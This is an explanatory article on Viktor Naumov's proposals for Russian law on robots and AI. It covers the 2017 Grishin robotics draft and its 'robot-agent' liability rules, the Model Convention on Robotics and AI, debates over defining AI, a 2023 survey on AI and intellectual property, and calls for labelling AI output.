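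The legal questions about automated contracts lead fairly directly to robots. If a fridge orders milk that nobody wants, a court has to decide whether anyone agreed to buy it. In their 2017 robotics paper, Arkhipov and Naumov cite the concept on this point and treat automated "agents" as part of the legal problems of the Internet of Things. Robots make the problem more serious because they can also injure people.

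The robotics work also reused the method. In a 2017 press release, Dentons placed the robotics draft in a series of such concepts, which also covered 3D printing and virtual worlds. Naumov and his colleagues kept working on the first concept in the series, on the Internet of Things. In its second version, *Open concept "Internet of Things"* (2019), they concluded that the legislation then in force could not deal with the problems, and suggested a general approach to each main problem.

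### The Grishin draft

The client for the robotics draft was Grishin Robotics, the investment company of Dmitry Grishin, who co-founded the internet company Mail.Ru Group. Some of the trade press got this wrong. The Lawyer Mag's *Global giant ponders role of Russian robots* reported that a law firm had "helped a government draft regulations" and that the government aimed to enact them early the next year, although it also named Grishin Robotics as the client. Arkhipov and Naumov wrote that the text was a starting point for discussion and not fit to go through parliament as it stood.

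They thought Russia should start early because lawmakers had been so late to regulate cars, aircraft and the internet. They mentioned a robotic arm that killed a worker at a Volkswagen plant in 2015 and a fatal crash involving a Tesla on autopilot. They suggested two signs that a technology needs its own rules: its problems could soon affect large numbers of people, and the machines are starting to work outside specialised places. A computer-controlled machine tool may be as complex as a robot, but it doesn't show the second sign because it stays in a factory.

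The draft would have amended the Russian Civil Code. It defines a robot as a device that can act, decide on its actions and assess their consequences using information from its surroundings, without full human control. Software alone, such as a chatbot or a share-trading program, would therefore fall outside the rules however independently it acted.

Under the draft, most robots would simply be property, a rule modelled on the law on animals. The Civil Code applies the general rules on property to animals unless the law provides otherwise, and the draft has almost the same sentence about robots in the next article. The comparison makes some sense, since a dog is also property that can act in ways its owner did not choose. The code forbids cruelty to animals, while the draft instead bans building functions into civilian robots that are knowingly meant to harm people.

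The more unusual proposal was the "robot-agent", a robot that takes part in trade in its own name. This proposal drew on company law. Like a company, a robot-agent would have its own property, make contracts and answer for its debts. The person in charge of it would have a role similar to a company's highest governing body, but would give instructions by changing its software settings.

A robot would get this status in two steps. The manufacturer would register the model with the state, which would be voluntary, and the owner would then announce publicly that this particular robot was starting work as an agent. The status would also have limits:

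- Robot-agents could work only in the kinds of business that the government allowed.
- Owners could not alter the registered model. If they did, they would have to suspend the robot until the register was up to date.
- Only a human or a company that owned the robot could represent its interests in court.
- Each robot would need an emergency function for legal disputes that it could not resolve. Anyone dealing with the robot could use it to suspend the transaction until a human or company stepped in, but would have to pay for any losses if they used it without good reason.

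The draft also provides for industry codes of conduct that would bind robots as well as their owners, with compliance built into the software. These codes are a form of self-regulation, which Naumov had favoured since his early book on the internet.

### Who pays when a robot causes a loss?

For example, an online grocer might give its delivery robot, which also buys stock, 300,000 rubles to spend. If the robot misread an order and agreed to buy cheese worth 2 million rubles from a farm, it could not pay.

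If the manufacturer never registered the model, or the grocer never made the announcement, the law treats the robot's actions as the grocer's own, and the grocer owes the full 2 million. The result should be the same if the grocer had authorised the robot to buy on its behalf. Authorisation requires a public statement and an electronically signed record in the robot's system, and the farm must be able to see the terms before it makes the deal.

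Without that authority, the robot is acting for itself. The farm can claim the robot's property, and the grocer is liable only up to the value of what it handed over. If that is only the 300,000 rubles, the farm loses 1.7 million.

The grocer is not liable if it proves that the actions of the developer, manufacturer or maintenance company caused the loss. That company is then liable to the farm even if it was not at fault, and the draft sets no clear limit on how much it might owe. The farm may well want the grocer's defence to succeed.

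If the robot knocks down a cyclist on its way to the farm, it is treated as property again. If its design makes harm more likely because nobody can fully control it, it counts as a "source of increased danger", the category Russian law uses for cars. Whoever was using the robot is then liable even if not at fault, and the limit no longer applies.

However, the draft lets the robot's user avoid paying an injured cyclist by blaming the manufacturer, which the Civil Code does not normally allow in such cases. The cyclist might have to give up a claim against a local grocer and pursue a robot maker abroad.

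### Should a robot be a legal person?

The cheese example shows the main practical objection to legal personality for robots, which is that an owner could keep the profits and leave other people with the losses. Companies create the same danger, but the law has had a long time to develop safeguards for them. The draft has some safeguards, such as the government's power to restrict what robot-agents do and the return of liability to the owner if the state removes a model from the register. But it sets no minimum amount of property for a robot-agent and does not make insurance compulsory. It leaves further conditions to a later law on robotics.

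Arkhipov and Naumov rely on the "fiction theory", which holds that a company is a person only because the law makes it one. On this view a robot could also be a legal person, even though it has no mind or feelings and, unlike a company, has no people inside it to act for it. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks legal personhood for robots is impossible, but it does not show that it would be useful. The grocer could get most of the same benefits by setting up a small company to own the robot.

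The authors wrote that the question was probably not yet very pressing in practice and that legal theorists would have to debate whether limited personality made sense at all. They still thought the theory was worth working out in advance. Naumov raises the issue more broadly in his lecture slides, where he lists "person", "thing" and "will" among the categories that law long treated as unshakeable but that are losing that status in this century.

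### The Model Convention

Arkhipov and Naumov had noted that robotics would need some common rules across countries, since a delivery drone can cross several of them on one trip. Naumov took up the international side with Andrey Neznamov, a colleague at Dentons. In early 2017 they started Robopravo, a non-profit research centre on the regulation of robots and AI, which Neznamov headed. Dentons signed a cooperation agreement with the centre that September.

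The Model Convention on Robotics and Artificial Intelligence followed in November. Robopravo's digest for that month contains all 42 articles. Neznamov and Naumov wanted to collect rules that experts had already proposed, add some of their own and start an international discussion. According to Miriam McNabb of the drone news site DroneLife, their sources included the Asilomar principles, which AI researchers had drawn up at a conference that year, and European proposals for a charter on robotics.

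The Grishin draft prompted the convention, but the two have little in common. A representative of Robopravo told the business news outlet RBC that they hardly overlapped in meaning. The convention has no detailed rules on compensation, and robots can be legal persons only where a country's own law expressly allows it. Most of the articles are about safety:

- A robot should not expose anyone to a greater risk of death or injury than the same activity would without robots.
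- Robots should keep a continuous record of their actions and operating conditions, in a "black box".
- A robot that physically interacts with people and is not under direct human control needs a "red button" that switches it off at once.
- People should know when they are dealing with a robot. Any interaction with AI requires their knowledge and consent.
- Developers should presume that an AI technology is dangerous until someone proves otherwise.

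The rule on consent resembles the principles of information and voluntary participation in the Internet of Things concept, though no source confirms that it came from there. Neznamov explained the reason for the presumption of danger in a Realnoe Vremya interview, *We must not allow to destroy mankind*. He believed that technology would improve the world, but that even a 0.000001% chance of AI destroying humanity was reason enough for lawyers to intervene.

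Under a separate section, military robots should have built-in limits that nobody can change and that comply with international humanitarian law. Armed forces should not use them to harm civilians and should keep deaths and injuries among enemy soldiers as low as possible. If a robot commits a war crime, the people controlling it are liable as they would be for any other war crime.

Some of the rules are hard to apply. Highly automated vehicles count as especially dangerous robots, which may have a potentially harmful effect on a person only under the direct control of another human. Read literally, this could rule out driverless cars. The preamble expresses concern that people rely too much on Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, but the rule for "intelligent robots" is close to Asimov's first law. Such robots must not harm people or allow harm through inaction, unless the harm is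 forced, justified and helps prevent something worse. A robot would have to make this difficult judgement from whatever information it had, even though its makers should presume it dangerous.

The authors sent the convention to the State Duma, the Foreign Ministry and Russia's representative at the United Nations. Sergei Zhigarev, chairman of the Duma's committee on economic policy, confirmed to RBC that the committee planned to consider it in the first half of 2018. Zhigarev was also a member of Robopravo's expert council and wrote an introduction to the digest, so his interest is weak evidence of wider support in parliament. There is no record of what the committee decided or of any response from the other two recipients. The authors had allowed for a slow start by including an article that let anyone adopt the rules voluntarily.

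### What counts as AI?

In 2021 and 2022, Naumov, Arkhipov and other colleagues published two articles on how Russian law should define AI, the second with "a critical approach" in its title. Naumov's own drafts show how hard it is to choose a definition. The Grishin draft has a precise definition, but it excludes the chatbots and image generators that have since caused much of the legal argument. The convention covers robots "in the broadest sense" and leaves the exact meaning to common usage in each country, or to an international technical standard if there is no common usage. The same machine could therefore count as a robot in one country but not in another.

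Naumov had also begun to apply his work on identification to AI. In a 2020 article he argued that AI systems should identify themselves before they deal with a person on anything that affects their rights, duties or lawful interests. This requirement is narrower than the convention's rule, which applies to any interaction.

### The 2023 survey on AI and creative work

In 2018, Naumov and Ekaterina Tytyuk, a lawyer in his practice, wrote about the legal status of AI "creativity". They returned to the subject five years later with Mikhail Fedotov and Ruslan Budnik of HSE. By then, clients who had rarely asked about the legal consequences of AI were asking more often. When Naumov's team at Dentons surveyed large businesses in several countries in early 2021, confidentiality was their top legal concern about AI, at 61%, and intellectual property was not among the main ones.

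The four carried out the new survey in spring 2023 at a Moscow-organised conference on authorship and published it as *Роль искусственного интеллекта в сфере интеллектуальной собственности* ("The role of artificial intelligence in intellectual property"). Fedotov, Naumov, Budnik and colleagues (2023) drew the multiple-choice options from preliminary interviews. The respondents were practising lawyers, business people, officials, teachers and students. The article does not give the number of respondents. The four considered the sample representative enough, but it covers only people who chose to attend a specialist event.

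Two thirds of the respondents thought that AI could not be creative, and half of those limited their answer to present technology. Most still wanted someone to have rights in what it produces. Asked who should own a work generated by an AI program, 41% chose the user and 23% the developer. Another 3% would divide the rights between the two, 4% would give the rights to the AI itself, and 16% thought no rights should arise.

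The authors conclude that 84% consider such works capable of legal protection. This figure is probably too high, because they subtracted the 16% from 100% and so included everyone who answered "other". Only 71% chose an answer that gives the rights to somebody.

Respondents answered differently about income. If a user starts a tune and a program continues it, 54% would split the income between the user and the developer, and 34% would give it all to the user.

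Fedotov, Naumov and their co-authors were less willing than their respondents to treat users as authors. Russian law recognises as author the person whose creative work produced the result. In their view, someone who only gives a program a general task is more like an employer ordering a piece of work than like its author. They thought it logical for mass-produced material with little or no human creativity to belong to the public domain. But a person who uses a program to carry out detailed instructions is the author, just as a painter using a brush is. The difficult cases lie in between, where the user, the programmers and the people who assembled the training data may all have contributed.

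The survey also returned to legal personality, asking whether AI could fall into "digital slavery" to humans. Most respondents (59%) thought not. The authors point out that an AI with legal personality that someone still owned would fit a dictionary definition of a slave. They argue, however, that the relationship would be very different if the law modelled AI on a company, which has a founder rather than a master. That works for an AI with no interests of its own, but calling the owner a founder would do little for an AI that could suffer or want things.

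The authors went beyond the survey results and proposed several new human rights, including the right to refuse digital technologies and the right not to be judged or coerced by AI. The latter mainly concerns online platforms, where AI may detect a breach of the rules, decide the case and carry out the penalty.

### AI-free zones and labelling

By 2024 Naumov was calling for "zones free from artificial intelligence" and for compulsory identification and labelling of everything that AI "touches". Both demands appear in one sentence of his article on managing technology rights, which does not explain where the zones would be or who would enforce them. The labelling proposal is relevant to his work for companies, because a business that cannot tell which of its texts and programs came from AI cannot be sure what it owns.

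"Touches" is so broad that it could cover a novel whose author used an AI spellchecker, and readers would soon stop noticing a label that appeared on nearly everything. The 2023 survey had included a more modest option, a general note that AI was involved, without naming the tools. Labelling also depends on honest users or reliable detection, neither of which Naumov addresses in that sentence.

### What the Russian state has done

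In their 2017 paper, Arkhipov and Naumov proposed four steps: a state strategy for robotics with a section on law, a general law on robots, changes to the existing codes and sector laws, and finally detailed rules from each ministry. In August 2020 the government took something like the first step when it approved a concept for regulating AI and robotics up to 2024 (order No. 2129-r). There is no evidence that the paper influenced this decision.

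The digital ministry published a bill on AI on 18 March 2026. It is unclear whether Naumov's proposals influenced it. Three months later, at the St. Petersburg forum, he was still asking the government to decide what it wanted from digital regulation.
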